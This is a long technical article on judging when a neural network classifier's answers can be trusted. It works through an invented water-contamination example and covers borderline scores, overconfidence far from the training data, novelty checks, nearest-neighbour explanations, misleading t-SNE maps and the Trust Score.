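A user who double-checks every score near the middle, such as 0.550, will catch many of the unstable answers without any of this work. In Miller and Blume's simulation, nearly all the disagreement concerned cases with true probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

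But users can recognize a borderline case from its score only if the weights are the right size. If overfitting had made the output unit's weights and bias ten times as large, B's logit would be 2 and its score 0.881, the same as A's current score. B would still be 0.07 from the boundary, and the same small change in its readings would lower its score from 0.881 to 0.269. Small training sets tend to produce weights that are too large, so users can miss borderline cases in the networks where recognizing them matters most.

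A single training run can also give an unstable case a reassuring score by chance. With 500 training cases, the simulated cases with true probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 got scores that covered a range of 0.36. One network could score such a case at about 0.8 and the next at about 0.5, and someone who has only the first network would have no reason to look further.

Even when the score really is near 0.5, the engineer can't tell from it whether to measure B again, collect more training samples, add a sensor or clarify what "contaminated" means. Repeating the measurement shows how much the score varies because of the sensors, and retraining on different samples shows how much it depends on the choice of training cases. If two laboratories label the same water differently, some of the uncertainty comes from the labels. If all these checks give stable results and the score stays near 0.5,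 the classes probably overlap, and another network trained on the same two readings is unlikely to do better.

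## Can a case far from the boundary be unreliable too?

Sample C would pass every check for borderline cases. Its readings of (6, 4) put it 6.7 standard deviations from the boundary, more than nine times as far as sample A, so no ordinary sensor error could change its class. But if the closest training sample has readings of (2, 1), C is 5 standard deviations from the nearest water that a laboratory has tested.

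C scores so high because it lies far out on the contaminated side of the boundary. The formula for the score does not include the distance to the training samples. Doubling C's readings to (12, 8) raises the logit from 19 to 39. The apparent chance of a mistake falls to about one in 87 quadrillion, even though the nearest training sample is now 12 standard deviations away.

### Why confidence keeps rising

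*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens to any ReLU network in almost every direction. The argument is simple for a network with one hidden layer. Along a straight line outwards from the average reading, (0, 0), each hidden unit can switch on or off at most once, because its weighted sum changes at a constant rate. After the last switch, the logit also changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is exactly zero, the logit rises or falls without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

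No unit switches on the line through C. The logit at t times C's readings is 20t − 1, so it is 19 at C and 39 at twice C's readings. In deeper networks, units can switch more than once, but the number of on-off patterns is finite and a straight line can't return to a pattern after leaving it. Switching therefore eventually stops, and the same conclusion holds. With several classes, the class whose logit rises fastest ends up with a score close to 1.

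The water network falls under an exception to the theorem. When the two readings have a negative sum and the first is larger, both hidden units output zero and the logit stays at −1. Readings of (0, −50) therefore get the same score as (0, −0.5), a confidence of 0.731 that the water is clean. Hein and colleagues consider such flat regions very unlikely in a normally trained network. With two hidden units, flat regions can cover a quarter of all directions, but with 20 units pointing in random directions, all of them would output zero in only about one direction in a million.

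Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling doesn't help, because a logit that grows without limit still does so after being divided by a constant. A temperature of 9.5 brings C's score down to 0.881, but the point (12, 8) still gets 0.984. MacKay's moderated score rises more slowly, because the variance of the logit also grows with distance.

To test how far out an input must be before a network's confidence reaches 99.9%, Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger numbers. The median multiplier needed was only 1.5 for LeNet trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three larger networks.

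Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Novel images usually got lower confidence than familiar ones. LeNet's mean confidence was 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. But the difference was too small to rely on. A cutoff low enough to accept 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters and 12% of the clothing. Training the network to give low confidence on noise images reduced the share accepted to 0.3% for clothing, but only to 31% for letters.

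### Hidden units that level off

Older small networks often use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, instead of ReLU. Its output levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and at −1 for large negative ones. If the water network used tanh with the same weights, its logit would be

z = 2 tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x2 − x1) − 1.

C's logit would be 1.96 and its score 0.877. At (12, 8) the score would be 0.881, and it would stay at 0.881 further out in the same direction.

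The less extreme score of 0.881 is supported by no more evidence than 0.999999994. Far from the data, each tanh unit outputs either 1 or −1, so the logit can only be 2, 0, −2 or −4. These logits give scores of 0.881, 0.5, 0.119 and 0.018, and which one a sample gets depends only on the direction in which it lies. In a network with 20 such units, the output weights can easily add up to a logit large enough to give a near-certain score.

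A radial basis function network behaves differently because each of its hidden units responds only to inputs near a particular training case. A typical unit outputs exp(−0.5d²), where d is the distance to that case. At a distance of 5, this is 0.000004. Even if the output weights added up to 100, C's logit would be below 0.0004 and its score would be about 0.5, provided the output unit has no bias. Hein and colleagues prove more generally that these networks give all classes nearly equal scores far from the data. The drawback is that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the classes overlap or that there is no training data nearby.

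### Can the extrapolation be right?

C may be heavily polluted. If a chemist knows that both sensors respond to the pollutant, very high readings on both are a good reason to flag C. But that knowledge comes from chemistry, and a fault in the power supply could produce the same readings.

Grefsrud and colleagues used two artificial data sets that show how much luck is involved. They trained networks on up to 10,000 cases with two inputs each. Nearly all of these cases lay within 60 units of the centre, but the test points were 700 to 1,000 units away. Most of the neural methods gave the second class a score of about 1 at these distant points in both data sets.

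The formulas that generated the data give the true probabilities. In one data set, the probability of the second class at 700 units is above 0.999, so the networks were right. In the other, the second class is more common at 30 units, but the first class is more common beyond about 63. At 700 units the probability of the second class is practically zero, so the networks were almost certain of the wrong class. Fewer than one training case in 10,000 lies beyond 63 units, so the training sets contained almost no evidence of this reversal. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that falls back on its starting assumption where there is little data, gave scores of about 0.5 in both data sets.

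The neural methods' uncertainty estimates were mostly close to zero at the distant points. One of these methods compares several separately trained networks, and their predictions usually agreed there. If the water network were retrained 200 times, all 200 versions could therefore flag C without making the flag any more trustworthy.

### Checking the inputs separately

The score doesn't measure how unusual a case is, so the engineer needs a separate measure. Christopher Bishop proposed one for small networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. Without using the labels, the engineer estimates the density of the training inputs, meaning how closely packed they are around each point. A new case counts as novel if the density around it is below a threshold, whatever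 its score.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, describe the reasoning as a comparison between two explanations of a case. Either it comes from the same source as the training data, with density p(x), or it comes from somewhere else. Since nobody knows what "somewhere else" looks like, Bishop gives it a constant density q. If a share a of all cases is novel, Bayes' rule gives

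P(novel, given x) = aq / (aq + (1 − a)p(x)).

Suppose the water training data follow a round bell curve, 1% of new samples are novel, and novel readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10 on each sensor. Then q is 1/400, or 0.0025. For sample A, p(x) is 0.085 and the probability of novelty is 0.03%. For C, p(x) is less than a trillionth, so C is almost certainly novel. The probability of novelty passes 50% at 4.2 standard deviations from the average. The range is arbitrary but makes little difference here, since one ten times as wide would move the 50% point only to 5.2 standard deviations.

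The check can also miss novel cases. In Zhang and Wischik's simplest example, data from a different source have the same average as the training data but a much smaller spread, so these novel cases have a higher average density than the training cases. A pair of broken water sensors that always report the average reading would also pass, because the bell curve is highest at (0, 0).

The problem gets worse with many inputs. If a case has 100 independent standardised inputs, its distance from the average is typically about 10. Practically no training case comes within 5 of the average, yet the density is highest there. Density models of images can also fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to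 those photographs.

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) measured a similar failure in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*. In about 92% of pairs, their density model rated an image of a house number as more familiar than a photograph of the kind it had trained on. An ordinary image classifier was more confident about the photograph in about 85% of pairs, so its score was the better check for novelty here. Density is most useful for networks with a handful of inputs, like the two water sensors.

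### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

B and C both call for caution. B's readings are common, but the network can't separate the classes there, while C's readings are unlike anything in the training set. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson proposed a separate rejection rule for each problem. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) describes how the two rules work together. The program first checks the combined density of all the classes and assigns no class if it is too low, which is called distance rejection. Otherwise, it checks the highest class probability and rejects the case as ambiguous if that is too low.

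The water sample results below use a density limit of 0.000025, which corresponds to the 4.2 standard deviations mentioned above, and a minimum confidence of 0.65. Sample D is new and lies exactly on the boundary.

| Sample | Readings | Confidence | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.881 | 0.085 | Contaminated |
| B | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.550 | 0.144 | Ambiguous |
| C | (6, 4) | 0.999999994 | 0.0000000000008 | Unfamiliar |
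| D | (5, −4.5) | 0.500 | 0.00000000002 | Unfamiliar |

D has no training samples nearby, and its score is 0.5 only because the boundary extends that far. The order of the checks matters here because someone who looked at the score first could conclude that the classes overlap around D.

One score can't show both which class fits better and whether either class fits at all, because the class scores have to sum to 1. Even a perfectly calculated class probability depends only on how the classes compare at a given point. If C's readings are extremely rare in contaminated water and 178 million times rarer still in clean water, "contaminated" gets a probability close to 1. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives the example of a program trained to recognise known bacteria, which may confidently assign a new kind to one of the known classes.

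Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list several sources of novel cases, including broken sensors, gradual changes in the data and inputs designed to fool the classifier. They note that a novelty check can work as a filter in front of an existing network without retraining it. Because such a filter uses only the inputs, it can't catch ambiguous cases like B.

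### A routine check in chemistry

Chemists who predict toxicity and other properties from a compound's structure routinely make this kind of check. They call the range of compounds for which a model is reliable its applicability domain. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. The third requires "a defined domain of applicability".

Regulators later found that validating the model wasn't enough. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that "even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions" and adds principles for judging each prediction. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a compound clearly outside the domain, unless they have a good reason to use it, such as when a laboratory test is technically impossible. Predictions near the edge of the domain may be more uncertain and need a closer look.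 The framework draws on ten years of experience evaluating such predictions at ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency.

The OECD doesn't prescribe how to define the domain. One simple measure is leverage, which comes from linear regression and describes how far a case is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread of each input and the correlations between them. For two standardised, uncorrelated inputs and n training cases, it is

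leverage = (1 + x1² + x2²) / n.

A common rule flags any case with more than three times the average leverage. The average here is 3/n, so the limit is 9/n. Case A has a leverage of 2.25/n and case B has 1.2/n, so the rule flags neither. Case C has 53/n, almost six times the limit.

Leverage can miss an unusual sample in the middle of the data. If all the clean training samples were near (−2, −2) and all the contaminated ones near (2, 2), a new sample at (0, 0) would be far from every one of them but have the lowest possible leverage. Measuring the distance to the nearest training samples avoids this problem. For example, an engineer could find the distance within which 95% of training samples have a neighbour, and flag any new sample whose nearest training sample is further away.

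Hanser, Barber and colleagues complain in *Applicability domain* (2016) that the variety of methods confuses users and makes models hard to compare. They suggest assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision.

A prediction outside the domain can still be right, but errors seem to become more common away from the training data. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in large image classifiers, and it may partly explain why Friesacher and colleagues' drug-candidate networks were so poorly calibrated.

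### What a check of scores near 0.5 misses

Someone who inspected only the scores between 0.35 and 0.65 would miss 7 of the 16 errors in the invented water test. Inspecting every answer with a confidence below 0.95 would still miss 5.

A density check probably wouldn't find them either, because the test samples come from the same source as the training data and most have ordinary readings. The check is useful for samples like C, which an inspector working outwards from 0.5 would reach last.

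Some errors pass both checks. If a factory starts releasing a pollutant that neither sensor can detect, the contaminated water will have the same readings as clean water. The network can then classify it as clean with high confidence, and the density check will not flag it.

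## How can a new case be shown among the training cases?

An engineer who doubts the flag on sample B can compare B with training samples that the laboratory has already tested. The engineer chooses a measure of distance, finds the training samples closest to B, decides which to show, and displays those with their true labels and the network's answers.

Four invented training samples are enough to show how this works. The distances in this table are straight-line distances between the standardised readings:

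| Training sample | Laboratory result | Distance from B | Network's score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.31, 0.08) | Clean | 0.15 | 0.445 | Clean |
| (0.52, 0.36) | Contaminated | 0.20 | 0.681 | Contaminated |
| (1.06, 0.58) | Contaminated | 0.76 | 0.907 | Contaminated |
| (2, 1) | Contaminated | 1.79 | 0.993 | Contaminated |

The network flags B as contaminated with a score of 0.550, but B's nearest neighbour is clean. The second nearest is contaminated and only slightly further away. B lies on the line between these two samples, which are just 0.35 apart, and the boundary also passes between them. The engineer can't see any of this from the score alone.

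A wrong answer on one of B's neighbours would suggest that the network fits this region badly. A right answer is weaker evidence, since the network was trained on that sample's label. For a fairer check, the engineer can retrain the network without that neighbour and then test it on the neighbour.

### What counts as close?

Distances should use the same rescaled inputs as the network. Otherwise, a sensor whose readings vary by hundreds of units would outweigh one whose readings vary by less than one.

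*Measuring the prediction difficulty of individual cases in a dataset* warns that distance is unclear when cases mix numbers and categories. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) measured similarity between cases in data about people who had been drinking. For a number such as body weight, they divided the difference by the largest possible difference and subtracted the result from 1. For a category, they scored a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0. They then averaged the scores across all features. This rule makes "no meal" as different from "snack" as from "full meal". Cummins and Bridge point out that ranking the four meal sizes would fix this, giving "no meal" and "snack" a similarity of 2/3.

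Inputs unrelated to the class can also outweigh the ones that matter. Suppose the engineer adds 20 irrelevant, independent measurements to the two sensor readings. Two randomly chosen samples would typically be about 6.3 apart on those measurements alone, so the 0.15 difference between B and the clean sample would hardly affect which sample was nearest.

Even one irrelevant input can make the nearest training cases a poor guide to a new case's class. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial data set with two inputs. The classes alternate like a zebra's stripes along one input, and the other input is irrelevant. Ordinary nearest neighbours do poorly on this data set because a case from the next stripe can be closer than a case further along the same stripe.

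No distance measure is best for every problem. *A rank weighted classification for plasma proteomic profiles based on case-based reasoning* cites comparisons on public data sets in which no measure was clearly better than the others across all the sets. So the engineer should name the measure next to the list of neighbours, and check whether another reasonable measure gives a different list.

### Using the network to measure distance

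A trained network has already learned which inputs to use, so it can supply a measure of the distance between cases. Caruana and colleagues proposed this in 1999 for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a survey, describes the procedure. The program records the outputs of the hidden units for the new patient and for every training patient. It then calculates the straight-line distance between the new patient's outputs and each training patient's, and shows the training patients with the smallest distances. According to the survey, the 1999 paper gave no detailed results and no trial with users.

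In the water network, the hidden units output (0.6, 0) for B, (0.39, 0) for its clean neighbour and (0.88, 0) for the nearest contaminated case. In the hidden layer, the clean neighbour is 0.21 from B and the contaminated case is 0.28 away, so the clean neighbour is still the closer of the two.

The choice of measure matters more for sample A. Its hidden outputs are the same as those for readings of (4.0, −2.5), so the hidden-layer distance between the two samples is zero, although their readings are 4.2 apart. The match is good if the difference between the sensors has no bearing on contamination. Otherwise, the network is wrong to ignore that difference, so the hidden-layer distance makes two different kinds of water look identical.

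This is a serious risk when nobody knows what a network has learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a network for predicting pneumonia risk that was the most accurate of many models. Its developers decided it was too dangerous to use on patients because they didn't understand how it made its predictions. If such a network had wrongly learned to treat some high-risk patients as low-risk, its hidden units might place them among patients who really were low-risk, which would make the wrong predictions look correct.

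Another approach keeps the original inputs but gives more weight to those that affect the network's answer. Around 1999, a Korean group calculated such weights by setting one input at a time to zero and averaging the change in the network's output over the training set. Each input's weight is the same for all cases.

Using a single weight for each input can be wrong in parts of the input space. In the water network, the two sensors should have equal weight where the first reading is larger. Where the second reading is larger, the logit is 3x1 + x2 − 1, so the first sensor should have three times the weight of the second.

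Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculate the weights separately for each new case. Their program makes many copies of the case, each with one input changed, and records the network's prediction for every copy. It fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. It then uses the sizes of the model's coefficients as the weights when searching for the nearest training case.

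The network classes a water sample with readings (0, 0.8) as clean. One training sample, at (0.2, 0.8), is 0.2 away, and the network flags it. Another, at (0, 0.5), is 0.3 away, and the network classes it as clean. Multiplying the differences in the first and second readings by their local weights of 3 and 1 changes these distances to 0.6 and 0.3, so the second training sample becomes the nearest.

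Nugent and Cunningham demonstrated the method on a network that predicts a person's blood alcohol content from weight, gender, last meal, time spent drinking and amount drunk. This network outputs a quantity instead of a class, but the search works the same way. In one example, the network predicted a content of 12 for an 85 kg man who had drunk 4.9 units in an hour. The program retrieved an 80 kg man who matched him on every other input and had a measured content of 14, and added a sentence explaining that the second man's lower weight raised his figure.

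In another example, a man had drunk nothing, and only the amount of alcohol mattered in the local model, as it should. A single set of weights for all cases would not have shown this. The paper contains three such examples but no test with users. It calls the explanations convincing but does not measure how well the linear model matched the network. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) later extended the idea to classification with a local logistic regression.

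### How well do the neighbours match the network?

Kenny and Keane (2019) compared several of these measures in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. They call the arrangement a twin system because a network makes the prediction and a nearest-neighbour program uses the same training cases to explain it.

Their own method compares how much each input contributes to the output, rather than the input values themselves. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. For a network, they estimate the contributions by tracing the output back through the layers with existing techniques such as DeepLIFT. Two cases are close if each input contributes a similar amount to the output in both.

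In the water network, A's readings contribute 2 and 1 to the logit, while readings of (4.0, −2.5) contribute 8 and −5. Both pairs of contributions add up to 3, but the distance between the pairs is 8.5. The contribution distance therefore captures a difference missing from the hidden-layer distance.

Kenny and Keane trained networks with one hidden layer on seven data sets with 16 to 127 inputs. They measured how often a test case's nearest neighbours predicted the same class as the network. Average agreement was 91.1% with unweighted inputs, 93.3% with Nugent and Cunningham's local linear weights, and 99.0% with contributions from DeepLIFT. Two methods that use a single set of weights for all cases reached 94.4% and 94.9%, so local weights weren't always better.

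On the breast cancer data, agreement rose from 89.5% to 98.3%, but those percentages fit a test set of only 57 cases, so the improvement would be just five cases. With more than two classes, the method calculates each case's contributions to the class that the network predicted for it. This may build some of the agreement into the measure and could partly explain the perfect scores on three data sets.

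Before comparing the weighting methods, Kenny and Keane also removed every training case that the network had misclassified, to keep the comparison clean. When they left those cases in, agreement fell but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. However, someone checking a doubtful answer needs to see exactly those cases. High agreement also means only that the neighbours reproduce the network's answers well. If the network is wrong about B, neighbours that reproduce its answer will be wrong too.

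It therefore makes sense to list the new case's nearest training cases twice, once by distance between scaled inputs and once by a network-based distance. If both lists contain the same cases, the choice of measure matters little. If they differ, the engineer can check which inputs have little or no effect in the network and whether that is appropriate.

### Which cases should the display include?

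A case between the new case and the decision boundary can be more informative to show than the nearest neighbour. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue that such a case gives more convincing support. This is an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that holds for a weaker example should hold all the more for a stronger one. For instance, if a man of your weight was over the drink-drive limit after four pints, you are probably over it after five.

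Sample A's nearest neighbour is the contaminated sample at (1.06, 0.58), only 0.10 away. But both of that sample's readings are higher than A's, so A could still be clean. The contaminated sample at (0.52, 0.36) is farther away, at 0.50, but both of its readings are lower than A's. If higher readings make contamination more likely, A is probably contaminated too.

Doyle and colleagues' method needs an expert to draw a curve for each input and class, showing how useful a given difference in that input is for an explanation. Five inputs and two classes therefore require ten curves. Cummins and Bridge replaced the curves with rules that need only a measure of similarity. They first find the case of another class nearest to the new case. Their simplest rule then picks the case of the predicted class closest to that other-class case. A stricter rule also requires the chosen case to be closer to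 the new case than the other-class case is. A third rule applies this requirement to each input separately and gives priority to cases that meet it on the most inputs.

For A, all three rules choose the sample at (0.52, 0.36). For B, the simplest rule chooses the same sample, but that sample is further from the boundary than B, so it is not an a fortiori case. The other two rules find no suitable sample and default to the nearest contaminated one, which is also (0.52, 0.36). A label such as "even this weaker sample was contaminated" would therefore be false for B.

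With a neural network, the engineer can check this directly. An a fortiori case for a flagged sample must be contaminated and have a logit between 0 and the sample's own. A's logit is 2, so the chosen sample, with a logit of 0.76, qualifies. B's logit is only 0.2, and no contaminated training sample has a logit between 0 and 0.2. Borderline cases will often lack an a fortiori case because the range between their logits and 0 is so narrow.

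Cummins and Bridge tested their rules on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs, using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a network. The three rules fell back on the nearest case of the same class for 20%, 41% and 24% of the test cases. In a separate comparison, 30 staff and students usually found the rules' choices more convincing than those of Doyle and colleagues' method. But every prediction in that comparison was correct, so it didn't test whether seeing the chosen case helps people notice a wrong prediction.

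The nearest case of the other class is more useful for finding errors. For B, this is the clean sample at (0.31, 0.08), whose readings are lower by 0.09 and 0.12. If each sensor has a typical error of 0.1, as in the earlier example, measurement error alone could explain the difference, so the engineer can see that B is worth measuring again.

A typical member of the class gives a newcomer an idea of what sensor readings from contaminated water look like. Of the three contaminated samples, (1.06, 0.58) is a reasonable choice because it has the smallest total distance to the other two. However, it is 0.76 from B, so it does little to explain why B was flagged.

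For a borderline case, the display should therefore include at least the nearest case of each class. Cummins and Bridge similarly suggest showing cases that support each of the competing answers when a prediction is uncertain. Showing only cases that agree with the network would hide B's closest neighbour.

### Can a map show the same thing?

A map shows many training cases at once. With two inputs, an ordinary scatter plot is exact because each sample's position is its pair of readings. The engineer can draw the boundary on it and see that B is beside the clean sample and C is far from everything else.

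If a network has two hidden units, you can also plot their outputs against each other. This plot shows exactly what the output unit receives, however many inputs the network has. In the water network, the boundary on this plot is the straight line 2h1 − h2 = 1. B, its four training samples and C all lie on the horizontal axis, because the second hidden unit outputs zero for all of them. However, A and the sample at (4.0, −2.5) appear as a single point.

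With more inputs and more hidden units, a flat map has to distort some of the distances between cases. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the cases onto the two directions in which they vary most. This projection can only shrink distances, so cases that are far apart on the map are also far apart in the original space, but cases that look close may not be.

Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep neighbours together instead. t-SNE first converts the distances d from case i to the other cases into similarities:

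similarity of j to i = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / sum over all other cases k of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).

The width σ_i depends on how crowded the data are around case i. The program then moves points on the map until the similarities between them match those in the original data as closely as possible. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that UMAP works in a related way but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which produces more compact clusters.

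Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the similarities t-SNE calculates, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula by the same number. For example, B's distances to its two nearest neighbours are 0.15 and 0.20. Adding 100 to every squared distance would change these distances to 10.001 and 10.002, which are practically equal, yet t-SNE could draw the same map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. A wide gap between "clean" and "contaminated" on such a map therefore doesn't show that the classes are easy to tell apart.

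A t-SNE map can be especially misleading for borderline cases. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) drew 500 points from two overlapping bell curves, then gradually moved an extra point from the centre of one curve to the centre of the other. Near the midpoint, moving it 1% of the way made it jump from one cluster on the map to the other. The data had only two dimensions, so a plain scatter plot would have shown the overlap exactly. On a t-SNE map, a slightly different reading for B could likewise move it from deep among the contaminated samples to deep among the clean ones.

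Similar distortions occur with real data. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP drastically separated 4s from 1s and 7s from 1s in a standard collection of handwritten digits, although some of these digits are similar and easily confused.

t-SNE can also place novel cases among ordinary ones. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, using 30 measurements of each. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary transactions, whereas PCA kept most of them separate. When Liu and colleagues applied t-SNE to features from a large image network, it placed some pictures of textures inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. An unfamiliar sample like C could therefore look ordinary on a t-SNE map.

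Adding the new case can change the rest of the map. In one experiment by Bergam and colleagues, a t-SNE map of 400 points with 2,000 measurements each showed two clear clusters, which vanished when the researchers added a single point at the average of the data. A single point had less effect on UMAP, and the problem may not occur at all in data with few inputs. But a new case halfway between two classes is the kind that people want to place on a map.

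Drawing the map several times isn't a sufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the map stays very stable despite fitting noise. Liu and colleagues score how far a point would move on the map if its inputs changed moderately. In their texture experiment, this score ranked a misplaced texture above an ordinary picture about 75% of the time, so it helps but misses many misplaced textures.

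The list of neighbours is safer because its distances come from the original inputs, or from a measure the engineer chose. It should include a distance for comparison, such as the typical distance between a training sample and its nearest neighbour. Without one, the list for C looks reassuring, because the network flags C and its nearest neighbour is contaminated. The comparison would show that this neighbour, at a distance of 5, isn't similar to C at all.

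A simple plot can also be exact if each axis shows something the engineer has calculated. For example, the horizontal axis could show the distance to the nearest clean sample and the vertical axis the distance to the nearest contaminated one. B would then be at (0.15, 0.20) and A at (0.81, 0.10), while C would be far out on both axes. The same plot works with 50 inputs. If people still want a t-SNE or UMAP overview, the engineer can draw lines from the new case to its true nearest neighbours to make a misplaced point visible.

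### When the neighbours mislead

A neighbour's label may be wrong. If the sample at (0.31, 0.08) was really contaminated and the laboratory mislabelled it, the correct labels of B's closest neighbours would all support the flag, and the doubt about B would come from a clerical error. Cummins and Bridge warn that cases near the boundary, which their rules for a fortiori cases select, are especially likely to have wrong labels or values. Deleting every case that disagrees with its neighbours would remove some errors, but also some unusual cases that are correct. Checking the original laboratory records of the few neighbours on display is slower but safer.

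The display can also reveal labelling problems. Kenny and Keane show a handwritten 6 that an image network classified as a 0. Its three nearest training images looked like 6s but were all labelled 0, which helps explain the mistake and identifies training cases worth checking.

Privacy is a bigger concern when the training cases describe people than when they describe water. Nugent and Cunningham's method needs the original training data, so an organisation can't delete the records after training the network, and every explanation shows one person's record to someone else. Removing names may not be enough, because someone who was in the pub that evening might recognise a drinker in the Dublin data from their gender, weight, last meal and number of drinks. Rounding the values or hiding some of them reduces the risk, but it may also hide the difference that explains the prediction.

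Too much detail makes cases hard to compare. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle with cases that had 14 attributes. Showing only the most important attributes would make the cases easier to read, but Cummins and Bridge note that users may then suspect that something is being hidden from them.

Finally, the resemblance may not have affected the network's answer. Two patients may match closely on age and weight even though the network hardly uses either. Looking up similar cases after the prediction doesn't show whether the network relied on the similarity. The engineer can test this by changing the shared inputs one at a time and watching the score. To find out whether a particular neighbour influenced the answer, the engineer can retrain the network several times with it and several times without it, since a single retraining could change the score by chance.

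Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by building the cases into the network. Each stored case becomes active when a new case is close enough to it, and the active cases together determine the predicted class, so the cases shown are the ones that produced the prediction. On a breast cancer data set with 569 cases, their model was 98.6% accurate, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used test accuracy to decide when to stop training and reported results from the best settings. Their approach also replaces the existing network, so it can't explain why the water network flagged B.

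## Does distance to the training cases predict errors that the score misses?

The network flags sample B as contaminated, but B's nearest training sample is clean. The Trust Score measures this kind of disagreement for every answer. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed it to work with any trained classifier. It found errors better than the classifiers' own confidence did on data with few inputs, but on images it has mostly done no better, and often worse.

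### How the Trust Score works

The program first trims each class to its dense region. For every training case, it finds the smallest radius around it that contains k cases of its class, including itself. A large radius means the case is isolated. The program then removes the fraction α of each class with the largest radii. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation, which tests settings on parts of the training data held back in turn. With 100 clean training samples and α = 1/16, the program would remove the six most isolated.

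Trimming protects against outliers and some wrong labels. A clean sample mislabelled as contaminated usually lies far from the contaminated samples, so it has a large radius and trimming removes it.

For a new case, the program then calculates

Trust Score = distance to the nearest remaining case of any other class / distance to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class.

A Trust Score above 1 means the nearest training case belongs to the class the network predicted, and a value below 1 means it belongs to a different class. The Trust Score can be any positive number, so it isn't a probability.

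The four training samples from the previous section are too few to trim but enough to show the ratio. Sample E has readings of (4.0, −2.5) and the same logit as A.

| Sample | Confidence | Distance to nearest clean sample | Distance to nearest contaminated sample | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.881 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.550 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.999999994 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
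| E | 0.881 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The ratio marks B as suspect, but B's confidence already did. A and E better show what distance can add, because they have the same confidence but A is right beside a contaminated sample and E has nothing nearby.

C's plain distance of 5.0 shows how unfamiliar C is, but its ratio of 1.4 looks unremarkable. Doubling C's readings to (12, 8) lowers the ratio to 1.16, because both distances grow by nearly the same amount far from the data. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that a case lies between two classes or far from both, so the ratio and the plain distance should be read together.

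Trimming can also remove a useful warning. Training cases are often sparse near the decision boundary, so trimming could remove B's clean neighbour as an isolated sample. If the next clean sample was 0.9 away, B's Trust Score would then rise from 0.75 to 4.5. With a small training set, it makes sense to calculate the score with and without trimming. Jiang and colleagues skipped trimming on their larger data sets.

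*Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) describes a slightly older measure that uses a case's k nearest training cases in a late hidden layer instead of a ratio of single distances. Each neighbour gets a weight of exp(−distance), and the score is the predicted class's share of the total weight. With k = 2 and the water network's hidden layer, B gets 0.48, while A and C both get 1. C's two neighbours are both contaminated, so dividing by the total weight gives 1 however far away they are. The score works with any network, but Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested it on convolutional image networks and had to change the training procedure to get the best results.

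### What the theorem promises

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a high Trust Score means the network very probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it very probably disagrees. The best possible classifier always picks the more probable class for the given inputs.

How high or low the Trust Score must be depends on a margin γ. With unlimited data, the limits are 1/(1 − γ) and 1 − γ. If γ were 0.2, a score above 1.25 would mean agreement and one below 0.8 would mean disagreement. B's score of 0.75 would then mean that "contaminated" was the worse guess for B. The theorem doesn't cover values between the limits, and that range is wider with limited data.

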